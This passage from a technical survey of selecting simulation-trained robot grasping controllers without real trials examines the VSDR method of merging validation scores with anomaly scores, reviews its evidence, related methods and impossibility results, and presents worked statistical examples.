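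*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) applies the two steps in reverse order to choose image classifiers for a new kind of data without labels. It discards models with low accuracy on the original data and ranks the rest by a label-free score on the new data. Low accuracy on the original data predicted low accuracy on the new data, but high accuracy did not guarantee success, so accuracy on the original data is more suitable as a filter than as a final ranking. For the controllers here, rejecting those with validation scores below 0.60 and ranking the rest by likelihood would select B. However, the study set its cut-off using accuracy on the new data, and a team choosing without real trials has no equivalent information.

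A regression estimates the exchange rate from controllers that the team has already tested on the robot. It fits their real success rates to their two scores and applies the resulting formula to new candidates. Suppose the fitted formula is

real success = 60 + 0.5s + 0.4r,

with success and s in percent and r in nats. It predicts 57 percent for A, 55 for B and 24 for C, and adding D doesn't change these predictions. For D itself it predicts an impossible −40 percent, because a straight line has no lower limit.

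Bruch and colleagues needed only a small set of labelled searches to tune the weight in their sum, but in robotics each labelled example is a controller that needs its own set of real trials. The formula will also give misleading results if a given log-likelihood doesn't mean the same thing for the old networks as for the new ones.

### When a second signal helps

Whether log-likelihood can improve on the validation score alone depends on three correlations across the candidates. Let a be the correlation between validation score and real performance, b the correlation between log-likelihood and real performance, and c the correlation between validation score and log-likelihood. Validation score, log-likelihood and real performance are each measured in standard deviations from their means.

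The best linear prediction of r from s is c·s, so the new information in r is the remainder, r − cs. This remainder is uncorrelated with s, has variance 1 − c², and has covariance b − ac with real performance. Adding it with the best weight raises the squared correlation with real performance from a² to

R² = a² + (b − ac)² / (1 − c²) = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²).

The second signal adds nothing if b = ac, because its correlation with real performance is then what its overlap with the validation score would produce. If b is less than ac, the best weight on familiarity is negative. VSDR can't use a negative weight because it always rewards familiarity.

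In this example, a = 0.7 and b = 0.4. The table also gives the expected regret under the idealized model from the discussion of the optimizer's curse, for 32 candidates whose real success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Correlation between signals | Validation alone | Best weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0.70 (regret 6.2 points) | 0.81 (4.0) | 0.78 (4.6) |
| c = 0.4 | 0.70 (6.2) | 0.71 (6.0) | 0.66 (7.1) |

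If the signals are uncorrelated, even equal weights clearly improve on validation alone. With a correlation of 0.4, the best weights are barely better than validation alone, and equal weights are worse. The best weights on validation (s) and familiarity (r) are in the ratio (a − bc) to (b − ac), which is 0.70 to 0.40 when c is 0 and 0.54 to 0.12 when c is 0.4. Validation should therefore count 4.5 times as much as familiarity in the correlated case.

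Equal weights give a correlation of (a + b)/√(2 + 2c), so they beat validation alone only if

b > a(√(2 + 2c) − 1).

For a = 0.7, the correlation between familiarity and real performance must exceed 0.29 when c is 0, and 0.47 when c is 0.4. The two signals could easily be correlated, because training with broad randomization may both raise scores in held-out simulations and make real images look familiar.

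These formulas apply to weighted sums, but VSDR behaves much like a sum near the top of the pool. If a controller's normalized scores are 1 − x and 1 − y, with x and y small, their product is approximately 1 − x − y. A small shortfall therefore lowers the product by about the same amount on either measure, when it is expressed as a fraction of that measure's range in the pool. The warning about equal weights also applies to VSDR for this reason.

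### Why the right weights require real outcomes

A team can calculate c from the candidates' scores, but a and b depend on real performance. Suppose c is 0.4. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.4, the best weights are 0.54 for validation and 0.12 for familiarity. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.7, the weights are swapped. Both cases are compatible with the same validation scores and log-likelihoods, so a team can't tell them apart from these scores alone.

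Statisticians can sometimes estimate predictors' accuracy without knowing the outcomes by making assumptions about the errors. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) assumes that predictors' errors are independent given the correct answer. Any agreement beyond chance must then come from the predictors' shared relation to that answer. *Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (Afshar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to continuous scores that predict a yes-or-no outcome.

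In a simple linear model, let a and b be the correlations of validation and familiarity with real-world performance, and c their correlation with each other. If their errors are independent, c = ab. Two signals give only this one equation for two unknowns, so c = 0.28 fits a = 0.7 and b = 0.4 as well as a = 0.4 and b = 0.7. A third signal could make it possible to solve for both. Suppose a dynamics model's surprise, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, has a correlation of 0.35 with validation and 0.20 with familiarity. Then a² = 0.28 × 0.35 / 0.20 = 0.49, so a = 0.7 if validation is better than chance.

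But this calculation fails if the signals share errors. If a shared error raises the correlation between validation and familiarity from 0.28 to 0.40, the same method gives a = 0.84 and b = 0.48, overstating both. Afshar and colleagues allow predictors within a group to share errors, but they assume that different groups are independent given the outcome.

Another approach relies on most of the signals being good. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022) add the ranks from many label-free metrics after removing those that agree poorly with the consensus. They also present a theorem that adding ranks becomes more reliable with more metrics, provided the metrics are independent and each orders every pair of models correctly more than half the time. With only two signals, there is no majority to identify the bad one.

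Averaging ranks across metrics can favor the wrong model even when each metric is more likely than not to order any two models correctly. Suppose each metric has a 60 percent chance of ranking three models in the correct order, 1, 2, 3, and a 40 percent chance of ranking them 2, 3, 1. Every pair is ordered correctly at least 60 percent of the time, but model 1's average rank is 1.8 and model 2's is 1.6, so adding more metrics makes model 2 more likely to win. For averaging to work, the better model must also have the better average rank.

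Agreement can still be useful when there are many signals and candidates. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) used several label-free scores to nominate classifiers from each of nine training methods. They averaged the nominees' predictions and chose the candidate that agreed most with the average. Across seven tests on brain scans and chest X-rays, the chosen classifier's accuracy averaged 6.4 percentage points below the best candidate's, compared with 9.3 points when the best single score was used to choose. This method is harder to apply to robots, because two controllers can take different actions and both succeed.

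Label-free selection can also fail badly. In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied programs that train image classifiers from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Choosing by a label-free score lowered accuracy by up to 24 percentage points among programs written by AI agents, and by up to 43 among standard methods. They then tried using half the labels for selection instead of training. This raised accuracy by 19 to 26 points on eye scans, where label-free selection had failed, depending on how they chose which examples to label, but it lowered accuracy on four other datasets.

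A team without outcomes can still check how much its choice depends on the weights. *BenchScope* (2026) drew 10,000 random sets of weights for a ranking of language models on six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38 percent of the draws, and in 12 percent when the weights stayed closer to equal. Controllers A and B tie in a weighted sum when one percentage point of simulated success counts as much as one nat, so the team only has to decide whether a point should count for more or less than a nat.

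## How well the merged ranking predicted real performance

The right weights depend on real outcomes, so the case for VSDR's fixed rule rests on experiment. The only direct test is the grasping study itself, in which Leibovich and colleagues ranked 60 controllers in many ways and compared each ranking with the controllers' results on a real arm.

### Sixty controllers and one cube

Each controller had 20 steps to make a Franka Panda arm grasp a cube 4 centimetres wide, raise it at least 4 centimetres and hold it there. The controller received an image from a fixed camera facing the robot, the joint angles and the gripper's position. It could move the gripper in three directions, turn it about the vertical axis, and open or close it.

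Many of the 20 training settings were similar. Fifteen used heavy randomization, which replaced textures completely and varied the lights and the camera's position, angle and field of view. Eight of these differed only in how strongly they varied the lights. Four settings used mild randomization, with small changes around the original appearance, and one used none. With three seeds per setting, the pool held 45 heavily randomized controllers, 12 mildly randomized ones and 3 trained without randomization.

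The researchers tested every controller in two cycles of 49 attempts and recorded cumulative reward, success and strict success for each attempt. Cumulative reward gives some credit for reaching the cube. Success means that the cube was at the required height for at least one step, and strict success means that it then stayed there until the attempt ended. In the first cycle, 32.0 percent of attempts were successes but only 17.6 percent were strict successes, so the arm lost or lowered the cube in almost half of the successful attempts.

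Leibovich and colleagues computed validation scores by running each controller in three simulated tests, with heavy, mild and no randomization. They computed anomaly scores with five mixture sizes at each of five network layers, which gave 25 rankings, and used the sample of 100 real photographs for the main results. They then combined each anomaly ranking with each simulated test and compared every combination with three measures of real performance, which produced 225 results.

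### How much merging helped

VSDR's ranking had a higher Spearman correlation with real performance than validation alone in 195 of the 225 cases, or 87 percent. It beat the anomaly score alone in 86 percent. How much it helped depended mainly on the simulated test:

| Randomization in the simulated test | Average gain over validation alone | Largest gain | Cases where VSDR beat the anomaly score alone |
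|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 162% | 60% |
| Mild | 8% | 29% | 99% (mild and heavy together) |
| Heavy | 5% | 19% | 99% (mild and heavy together) |

The gains are percentages of the correlation that validation achieved alone, so they look largest where that correlation was low. An increase from 0.30 to 0.46 is a 53 percent gain, while an increase from 0.80 to 0.84 is a 5 percent gain. Because no correlation can exceed 1, the 162 percent gain is possible only if validation without randomization had a correlation of 0.38 or less on at least one of the three measures. For the same reason, a 5 percent gain is always an increase of less than 0.05.

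Merging therefore helped most when the simulated test was poor. Leibovich and colleagues explain that harder and more diverse scenes separate the controllers better and predict more accurately which ones will transfer. A team can build such scenes without taking any photographs. The 5 percent figure is the relevant one for a team that already validates under heavy randomization.

When the simulated test used no randomization, VSDR beat the anomaly score alone in 60 percent of cases, as the first row shows. In the other 40 percent, the team would have done at least as well by leaving simulation out. Much of the 53 percent average gain in that row must therefore come from how weak the simulated test was.

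Under heavier randomization, the validation score dominated the merged ranking. On their own, anomaly scores from mixtures with one or two clouds ranked the controllers noticeably worse than scores from larger mixtures. The number of clouds made much less difference after merging. This helps a team that can't tune the mixture, but it also means the anomaly score had less influence on the result.

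### Choosing a layer without real outcomes

Merging gave a lower correlation than validation alone in 30 of the 225 cases, and 26 of those 30 used activations taken just after a rectified linear unit. Two of the five layers were of this kind. Merging lowered the correlation in 29 percent of the 90 cases that used those two layers and in 3 percent of the 135 cases that used the other three.

The difference between a good and a bad choice can be very small. Each of these two layers is the same as the one before it, except that negative numbers have become zero. This may create the silent units described earlier, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

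VSDR also worked better with early layers. It improved on validation alone by 38 percent on average with activations from the image encoder or the first layer after it, compared with 11 percent for the three later layers. A sensible default is therefore to use an early layer and avoid rectified activations. But Leibovich and colleagues could only learn this by comparing the layers in 130 hours of real trials. It is unknown whether the same layers work best for another robot, network or task, and a team can't check without running its own controllers.

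### The comparison with off-policy classification

VSDR also had a higher correlation than OPC and SoftOPC in all 225 cases. Those two methods, from Irpan and colleagues, score a controller by how well its value function picks out the actions from successful recorded runs. Leibovich and colleagues supplied them with 2,940 episodes from the real trials of the 60 controllers, and about 30 percent of the episodes were successful. They call this data a very strong advantage for OPC and SoftOPC, since VSDR used only photographs unrelated to the controllers.

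The advantage is smaller than it sounds. OPC and SoftOPC pool all the runs and ignore which controller produced each one, and only 49 of the 2,940 episodes came from the controller being scored. The methods also fit these controllers imperfectly. Soft actor-critic uses a separate network to choose actions, unlike the controllers Irpan and colleagues had in mind, and the values here estimated a cumulative reward that included credit for reaching, not the chance of success. The comparison is good evidence that photographs and simulation can beat off-policy classification on this task with this training algorithm, but weak evidence that recorded outcomes are less useful in general.

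Leibovich and colleagues also multiplied the validation score by the OPC and SoftOPC scores separately, instead of by the anomaly score. This improved both methods, but in most cases they were still no better than validation alone. VSDR beat the combination with OPC in 92 percent of cases and the combination with SoftOPC in 88 percent.

### The measurement ceiling

Even a perfect prediction would not match the measured ranking exactly, because 49 attempts leave some room for luck. The two cycles of real trials show how much:

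| Measure | First cycle | Second cycle | Correlation between cycles | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reward | 15.49 | 15.39 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Success | 32.0% | 30.1% | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Strict success | 17.6% | 16.9% | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The upper bound for any ranking method is roughly the square root of the correlation between the cycles, because both cycles contain noise, while a perfect predictor has none. Leibovich and colleagues set the bound too low by using the correlation itself.

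To see this, let each cycle's result be the controller's true performance plus an independent error. If true performance has variance V across the controllers and the error has variance E, the correlation between the two cycles is

R = V / (V + E),

while the correlation between true performance and one cycle is

V / √(V(V + E)) = √R.

For strict success, √0.93 is about 0.96, so a method could exceed 0.93 without anything being wrong. The derivation is for Pearson's correlation and holds only approximately for Spearman's.

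Both cycles used the same laboratory, cube, camera and artificial light. Anything peculiar to that laboratory affects both cycles in the same way and so counts as true performance. The ceiling measures how repeatable the trials were in that laboratory, and the controllers might rank differently in another room.

With a ceiling this high, noise in the trials explains very little of any disagreement between VSDR and the real ranking across the whole pool. It matters much more among the best candidates, which are the ones a team actually has to choose between. If chance over 49 attempts were the only source of error, a correlation of 0.97 between cycles would imply that true success rates across the pool varied very widely, with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. If the ten best controllers succeeded about 80 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 8 points, chance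 alone would add an error of 5.7 points to each measured rate. The correlation between cycles for these ten would then be about 0.66, and even a perfect predictor of their true success rates would have a correlation of only about 0.81 with the measured rates.

### What sixty controllers can establish

The 225 cases are not independent. They combine three simulated tests, 25 anomaly rankings and three measures of real performance, all for the same 60 controllers, and the three measures come from the same attempts. If these controllers happened to suit VSDR, most of the 225 results would favour it. The 87 percent figure shows that the gain doesn't depend on one lucky choice of layer or mixture size, but it isn't the probability that merging will help with a new set of controllers.

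A rough calculation shows that the smaller gains could be due to chance. Suppose validation scores correlate with real performance at 0.80, merged scores at 0.84, and the two scores with each other at 0.95. By a standard test for comparing such correlations, a difference at least this large would appear about 8 percent of the time among 60 independent controllers even if the two scores were equally good. The evidence is weaker still because controllers that differ only in their seed are not fully independent. Resampling whole training settings, with their three seeds together, would give a fairer estimate of the uncertainty.

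The make-up of the pool can also raise the correlation. Suppose all 45 heavily randomized controllers did better on the robot than the other 15. A score that put the 45 above the 15 and ordered each group at random would then have an expected Spearman correlation of 0.56, even though it would reflect only the training settings, which the team already knows. Correlations within each group would show how well VSDR ranks controllers beyond separating the two groups.

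Leibovich and colleagues tested how the pool affects the result by making its members easier to tell apart. They first removed some of the seeds, then five of the eight settings that varied only the lights, and the correlation rose each time. This is consistent with VSDR separating types of training more easily than near-duplicates, but it doesn't prove it. Near-duplicates have similar real success rates, so luck in the real trials can reverse their order however good the method is.

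A larger gap in the evidence is that the study reports rank correlations but not selection regret, which is how far the grasp success rate of VSDR's top-ranked controller fell short of the best controller's 92 percent. In the idealized model from the discussion of the optimizer's curse, with 60 candidates and a standard deviation of 29 points, raising the correlation from 0.80 to 0.84 lowers the expected regret from about 13 points to 11. Both correlations are assumptions, and real success rates don't follow a normal distribution, so the study's own data would be far more informative.

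The experiment also covers only one task, with only visual randomization, so physics may have contributed little to the differences between controllers. Leibovich and colleagues list randomized mass and friction as future work.

### Replications and later tests

No independent team appears to have published a replication of VSDR as of October 2026. Leibovich and colleagues revised the study after reviewers' comments and presented it at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in May 2022, but the experiment was the same. In a company article, *Intel Labs’ Validate on Sim, Detect on Real (VSDR) Narrows Sim2Real Gap*, Leibovich and Jacob (2022) also describe that experiment. They call the results consistent "across the board", which is too strong given the 30 cases in which merging lowered the correlation.

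Later researchers have mostly worked on the problem without building on VSDR. Khor and Weng wrote in 2025 that they knew of no publication on how to select a controller after training has converged. Kim and colleagues compare their method RACE with three other scores that need no new trials, but they don't cite VSDR.

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes a larger experiment with a related aim. It tested 960 simulation-trained controllers, ten seeds for each of 96 image encoders, on a real robot with a red cube and two goal positions. The study looked for measurements that correlate with real performance, and recommends choosing models by how well their encoders generalize to unfamiliar images, either simulated or real. Like other signals from a shared encoder, this score is the same for all ten controllers that use the encoder, so it can't be used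 to rank them. The study also doesn't multiply the score by a validation score, so it supports one part of the merged ranking but doesn't test the merging.

RACE is the closest recent test of choosing among checkpoints without running them. For each moment in its recordings of successful runs, it measures how much the recorded actions varied across similar moments. This sets a tolerance, which is wide where the robot moves through open space and narrow where it has to place something precisely. A predicted action within the tolerance scores 1, and a larger deviation scores less. RACE then multiplies the scores along the run and averages the running product. If four steps score 1, 1, 0.5 and 1, the running product is 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the average is 0.75. If the 0.5 comes first, the average drops to 0.5, because an early mistake makes the rest of the recording less reliable for judging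 the checkpoint.

Kim and colleagues report selection results, which the grasping study lacks. In simulation, RACE had an average Spearman correlation of 0.83 with true performance across eight tasks. Its first choice was the best of the 12 checkpoints in only 44 percent of training runs, but the best checkpoint was among its top three in 75 percent and its top five in 95 percent. The average regret was 8 percent of the difference between the best and worst checkpoints, compared with 24 percent when choosing by validation loss, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. A correlation of 0.83 was therefore good enough for making a shortlist but much less reliable for picking the best checkpoint. VSDR might behave similarly, but its correlations come from a different task and a more varied pool.

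A team must choose RACE's settings without knowing outcomes, much as it must choose the layer in VSDR. RACE's average correlation in simulation fell from 0.80 with settings tuned to each task to 0.69 with one shared set, and its normalized regret rose from 0.090 to 0.135. Kim and colleagues used task-specific settings for their real-robot results.

### The same problem with image classifiers

Much more evidence comes from image classification, where researchers train a classifier on labelled "source" images, such as clip art, and adapt it to unlabelled "target" images, such as photographs. They also have to choose among many checkpoints without knowing which are accurate on the target images. Accuracy on the source images corresponds to a robot's validation score, and a measurement on the target images corresponds to the uncertainty signal.

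Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared selection scores on 1,000,000 checkpoints from ten training methods, each with 100 random settings, on 31 pairs of source and target. They computed the selection scores without the target images' labels, which they used only to check the results.

A high rank correlation can hide a bad first choice, so the weighted Spearman correlation gives more weight to checkpoints near the top of either ranking. On one pair, a score based on the classifier's confidence had an ordinary Spearman correlation of 0.85 with accuracy but a weighted one of only 0.25, because checkpoints with accuracies from 40 to 70 percent all received about the same score. The grasping study used the ordinary coefficient, so a similar weakness near the top could have gone unnoticed.

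Source accuracy alone had the highest average weighted correlation on two of the four groups of images and for six of the ten training methods. It did poorly on the other two groups, where the best score was one that rewards predictions that are both confident and varied. The method most like VSDR in approach measures errors on source images and gives more weight to images that resemble the target images. Neither its original version nor an improved one came first on any of the four groups. Musgrave and colleagues left out a method that fits a regression to source accuracy and four other signals, because it needs labelled target images from another task.

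Some combinations of source and target data worked well. For three training methods, the best score measured how well groups of source and target images with similar activations matched the predicted classes. The checkpoints chosen with it were 2.3 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the best available. Across all ten methods, the loss ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points when the most suitable score was used for each. Musgrave and colleagues could identify those scores only because they had the labels.

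On the largest group of images, choosing by source accuracy usually meant keeping the original model, which was very good at source images because it had trained only on them. For six of the ten methods, the chosen models were no more accurate on the target images than the original on any of the 12 pairs. With one of those six, perfect selection would have raised the average accuracy from 50 to 57 percent. Similarly, a controller trained without randomization could rank first in an unrandomized simulation because it had trained under the same conditions. The grasping study included only three such controllers, so this can't fully explain why the unrandomized simulation predicted real performance so poorly.

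A score that works on several sets of images can also fail on the next. Musgrave and colleagues used three sets to pick the best score for each training method, leaving out a pair that tests adaptation from plain handwritten digits to digits on coloured backgrounds. The score based on grouping images was the best for three methods. For one of them, it chose models that averaged 22 percent accuracy on the left-out pair, while the method's best models averaged 63 percent and the original model, without adaptation, reached 58 percent.

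## What goes wrong when the two signals disagree

A merged score doesn't show whether its two parts agreed. VSDR gives 0.36 to a controller with a normalized validation score of 0.9 and a normalized likelihood of 0.4, and also to one with those values swapped. The first controller does well in simulation, but the real images are unfamiliar to it. The second is familiar with the images but grasps poorly. Every combination of high and low scores has at least two explanations, and one extra measurement can often distinguish them.

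| Validation score | Anomaly score | Possible explanations | Measurement that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Harmless novelty, or reliance on details that exist only in the simulator | Simulated success after adding the novel feature |
| Low | Low | A weak controller trained on varied images, one that ignores its camera, or a simulated test harder than the real task | Change in actions when the cube moves; validation score for each condition separately |
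| Low | High | A bad controller, or a simulator fault combined with harmless novelty | Video of the simulated failures |
| High | Low | A good controller, or different physics behind similar images | Real response to a known command, compared with the simulated response |

### A new tablecloth

Suppose controller A has the highest success rate in the pool in simulation, 90 percent, but its anomaly score is high because someone has put a checked cloth on the real table. If the cloth is harmless, A might succeed 85 percent of the time on the robot. But A may have learned to find the cube by a hard-edged shadow that the simulator draws and real lamps don't produce, in which case it might succeed only 20 percent of the time.

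Suppose A has normalized scores of 1.0 for validation and 0.3 for likelihood, while B has 0.6 and 0.9 and really succeeds 60 percent of the time. VSDR gives A 0.30 and B 0.54, so it picks B whether or not A depends on the shadow. That is the right choice if A does depend on it, but if the cloth is harmless, choosing B lowers the real success rate by 25 percentage points.

To find out, the team can photograph the table without the cloth. If A's anomaly score returns to normal, the cloth was the cause, and the team can add the same pattern to the simulated table and repeat the validation test. A result near 90 percent would suggest the cloth is harmless. If the anomaly score stays high on the bare table, something else in the real images is unfamiliar. The team could then remove shadows from the simulation and see whether A's success rate drops sharply.

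Controllers often succeed in scenes that an uncertainty signal flags as unfamiliar. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) ran the model OpenVLA in 1,400 simulated scenes, each with one kind of change, such as a different background, camera position or object layout. The model succeeded in 751 scenes and failed in 649. A classifier trained to recognize changed scenes flagged 1,184 of the 1,400, so at least 535 of the flagged scenes, or 45 percent, ended in success. The classifier caught every changed camera position but only 61 percent of the changed layouts, so the absence of a warning is weaker evidence that the layout is unchanged than that the camera position is unchanged.

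In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) trained a controller to steer a simulated drone past obstacles, then tested it among four randomly placed ones. The change did no harm, since the controller's expected cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.02 lower than in training. Two standard detectors based on the controller's confidence still flagged 100 and 98.6 percent of the test sets.

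### Detecting only the changes that matter

The detector that Farid and colleagues propose flagged 0.1 percent of those test sets. It is task-driven, meaning that it responds only to changes that make the controller perform worse. The researchers train the controller in a way that guarantees, with high probability, an upper limit on its expected cost in environments like the training ones. They then run it in n new environments. If the average cost there exceeds the limit by τ, the probability of an average cost at least that high in environments no harder than the training ones is at most

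exp(−2nτ²).

Farid and colleagues tested a controller that had learned to grasp mugs with a guaranteed failure rate of at most 10 percent. If new objects came from the same distribution as the training mugs, the probability of three failures in a row would be at most 0.8 percent. When they gave the controller bowls on a real robot arm, the detector flagged the change after three attempts.

The detector avoids false alarms about tablecloths because it measures how well the controller performs in real runs, but a team with 60 candidates wants to avoid the expense of those runs. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to self-driving cars. The car's software forecasts how other road users will move, and a planner uses the forecasts to choose a path. A monitor calculates how forecasting errors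 affect the planner's cost and raises an alarm only when the errors are harmful. For example, a wrong forecast for a car behind a barrier may not matter. A grasping controller that maps images directly to actions has no separate planner, so the same calculation can't be used to check whether an unfamiliar tablecloth matters.

Other monitors check for a second sign of trouble. Römer and colleagues' monitor predicts failure only if the observations are unfamiliar and the sampled actions also have high entropy. Controller A could pass this test with the new cloth on the table, as long as its sampled actions agreed on a grasp. But a controller that relies on the wrong cue may move confidently to the wrong place, and this rule would miss that failure. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also pairs a measure of unfamiliarity with a second detector, and finds that the two catch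 different kinds of failure. *SAFE* (2025) notes that anomaly-based monitors treat any departure from successful runs as a failure, and instead trains a detector on recorded successes and failures. All these monitors work while a controller is running, so using them to choose among candidates would require running each one.

### Familiar images, poor grasps

Suppose a third controller, C, succeeds 45 percent of the time in simulation, and its uncertainty signal shows nothing unfamiliar in the real photographs. Its normalized scores are 0.4 and 1.0, so its merged score is 0.40, which puts it ahead of A at 0.30. If the tablecloth is harmless, VSDR has ranked a controller that succeeds 45 percent of the time above one that succeeds 85 percent of the time.

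C may be a weak controller trained on very varied images, and more training might improve it. Or its actions may not depend on its camera images at all, which would be an extreme form of the feature collapse described earlier. A controller that always reaches for the middle of the table will sometimes find a cube there. It could even look good in a hardware test if someone carelessly puts the cube back in the same spot each time.

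The team can distinguish these cases with photographs it already has. The 64 opening frames in the grasping study show the cube in 64 different positions. If C's first commands are nearly the same for all of them, it isn't using the camera to find the cube. If the commands move the gripper towards the cube, C is locating it and the problem is elsewhere, perhaps in closing the gripper.

A low validation score can also mean that the simulated test is harder than the real task. Leibovich and colleagues used heavy randomization that could switch the lights off, but one of their training settings always kept them on. A controller trained in that setting could fail in dark simulated scenes and still work well in a laboratory whose lights stay on. Multiplying the two signals would then penalize the controller for failures that could not occur there. Calculating separate validation scores for lit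 and dark scenes would reveal this without any new real data.

When validation is low and the anomaly score is high, the product is close to zero and the team discards the controller, which is usually correct. But the team could discard a good controller if a physics fault in the simulator lowers its validation score and a harmless tablecloth raises its anomaly score. RoboTwin had such a fault, which threw correctly placed objects out of their containers. Watching a few of the simulated failures would expose the fault.

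### When both signals are good and the controller still fails

Suppose the simulated arm stops as soon as it receives the command, while the real arm responds a tenth of a second late. A gripper approaching at 25 centimetres per second then travels another 2.5 centimetres, more than half the width of a 4-centimetre cube, and knocks the cube away. The delay doesn't show in a photograph of the scene, so a controller with the best validation score and the most familiar images still gets the highest possible merged score, 1, and ranks above a slower controller that would tolerate the delay.

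Measuring this delay takes a few minutes. The team commands a small movement, records when the joint sensors register it, and sends the same command to the simulated arm. To check friction, the team can lift the cube with a light, fixed grip force and compare how often the cube slips in reality and in simulation. Neither test requires running any of the candidates.

Farid and colleagues demonstrated an invisible change of this kind with a real drone and a fan. The controller used one depth image to choose a prerecorded manoeuvre. The researchers computed the image from the measured positions of the obstacles, so the wind couldn't affect it. Their detector's confidence that conditions were harmful rose with the wind speed, and it flagged the strongest setting, about 5 metres per second. It could detect the change because it used the measured costs of ten flights. An anomaly score based on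 the image, or on the controller's confidence in its choice, would have been the same with the fan on or off.

If a controller takes new images as it moves, wind or delay will eventually change those images by putting the drone or arm in the wrong place. But a ranking made before deployment uses photographs from a scripted routine rather than from the candidates' own runs. Even photographs of complete grasps may show nothing about friction if the scripted grip is strong enough to hold any cube.

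### Two worlds with the same data

No way of combining the scores removes this problem. Two possible real worlds might differ only in the cube's friction. Controller A grips lightly and moves fast, while controller B grips firmly and moves slowly.

| | A's real success | B's real success | Better controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-friction world | 80% | 60% | A |
| Low-friction world | 40% | 60% | B |

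The simulator is the same program in both worlds, so the validation scores are identical. The photographs are identical too, because the cube looks the same and the scripted routine grips it firmly enough to lift it in both worlds. Every number computed from these data must therefore be identical, including anomaly scores, merged scores and the output of any neural network.

A rule that uses only these data has to make the same choice in both worlds, however many photographs are added. If it picks A, the regret is 20 points in the low-friction world, and if it picks B, the regret is the same in the high-friction world. If it picks A at random with probability p, its expected regret is 20(1 − p) points with high friction and 20p with low friction. These add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more.

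Merged scores can still be useful. If nearly all real cubes have high friction, a rule that picks A will nearly always be right. But the team has to know or assume this, because the scores and photographs can't establish it.

### What has been proved

A proof in Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, uses the same kind of construction for classifiers. The learner gets labelled examples from a source, which here corresponds to simulation, and unlabelled examples from a target, which corresponds to reality. The paper considers three assumptions:

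1. The unlabelled source and target examples have similar distributions.
2. Some classifier in the set under consideration has low error on both source and target.
3. The same input has the same correct label in both, an assumption called covariate shift.

Earlier work had shown that assumptions 1 and 2 together are enough for successful learning. Ben-David and colleagues prove that neither assumptions 1 and 3 nor assumptions 2 and 3 are enough. Their proof for assumptions 1 and 3 alternates source and target examples along a line, so closely spaced that the two distributions look almost alike. All the source examples have label 0. The target examples all have label 0 in one possible world and label 1 in the other. Assumption 3 holds in both worlds because no target point appears in the source. The learner receives the same data in either world, and the error rates of any classifier it produces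 add up to 1 across the two. So for any learning method and any amount of data, there is a target on which the error is at least 50 percent with probability at least one half.

The earlier work also gives a bound that shows what unlabelled data can contribute. For any classifier h in the set,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + λ + d.

Here d measures how far apart the unlabelled distributions are, and λ is the lowest combined source and target error that any classifier in the set achieves. If h has a source error of 10 percent and both λ and d are 0.05, its target error is at most 20 percent. A team can estimate d without labels but needs labels to estimate λ. By analogy, an anomaly score gives evidence about something like d. In the two-worlds example, the effect of friction is part of what photographs leave unknown.

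Weighting source examples by how much they resemble the unlabelled target data can lower or raise the target error. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same labelled source data and the same unlabelled target data. As the samples grow, reweighting lowers the target error from 100 percent to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100 percent in the other. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner identify settings with stronger assumptions in which unlabelled target data provably help.

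Estimating a finished classifier's accuracy is closer to choosing among finished controllers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that accuracy can be estimated for arbitrary classifiers only if the source data, the unlabelled target data and the assumed kind of change together determine how the target labels depend on the inputs. No method can therefore work for every kind of change.

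Here is a robot version of their example. In simulation, half of the cubes are slippery. Eighty percent of the slippery cubes are shiny, compared with 20 percent of the others. A controller with a light grip succeeds only on cubes that aren't slippery, so its simulated success rate is 50 percent. The real photographs then show that 68 percent of the real cubes are shiny. There are two ways to interpret this:

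- If a shiny cube is as likely to be slippery as in simulation, then 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 61 percent of the real cubes are slippery, and the controller succeeds 39 percent of the time.
- If a slippery cube is as likely to be shiny as in simulation, then 80 percent of the real cubes must be slippery, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The controller then succeeds only 20 percent of the time.

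A competing controller that succeeds on 30 percent of cubes, whatever their surface, is worse in the first case and better in the second. So even which controller is better depends on an assumption that we can't test with the photographs.

These theorems concern classifiers and describe only the worst case. Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, average thresholded confidence. It calibrates a threshold as Majumdar and colleagues did for changed conditions, but applies it to the classifier's confidence instead of distances between activations. Its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods across several image benchmarks, although Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail for some kinds of change.

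### The assumption behind each method

Every selection method gets around the two-worlds argument by assuming something that rules out one of the worlds, collecting data that differ between them, or doing both.

| Method | Real data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score alone | None | The simulator's biases differ between candidates by less than their real success rates do |
| VSDR | Images | If the images are familiar, training also covered the real physics |
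| Average thresholded confidence | Images | The same confidence threshold works for simulated and real data |
| Transfer metric | States and actions | A controller does well where a model trained on its simulated experience predicts well |
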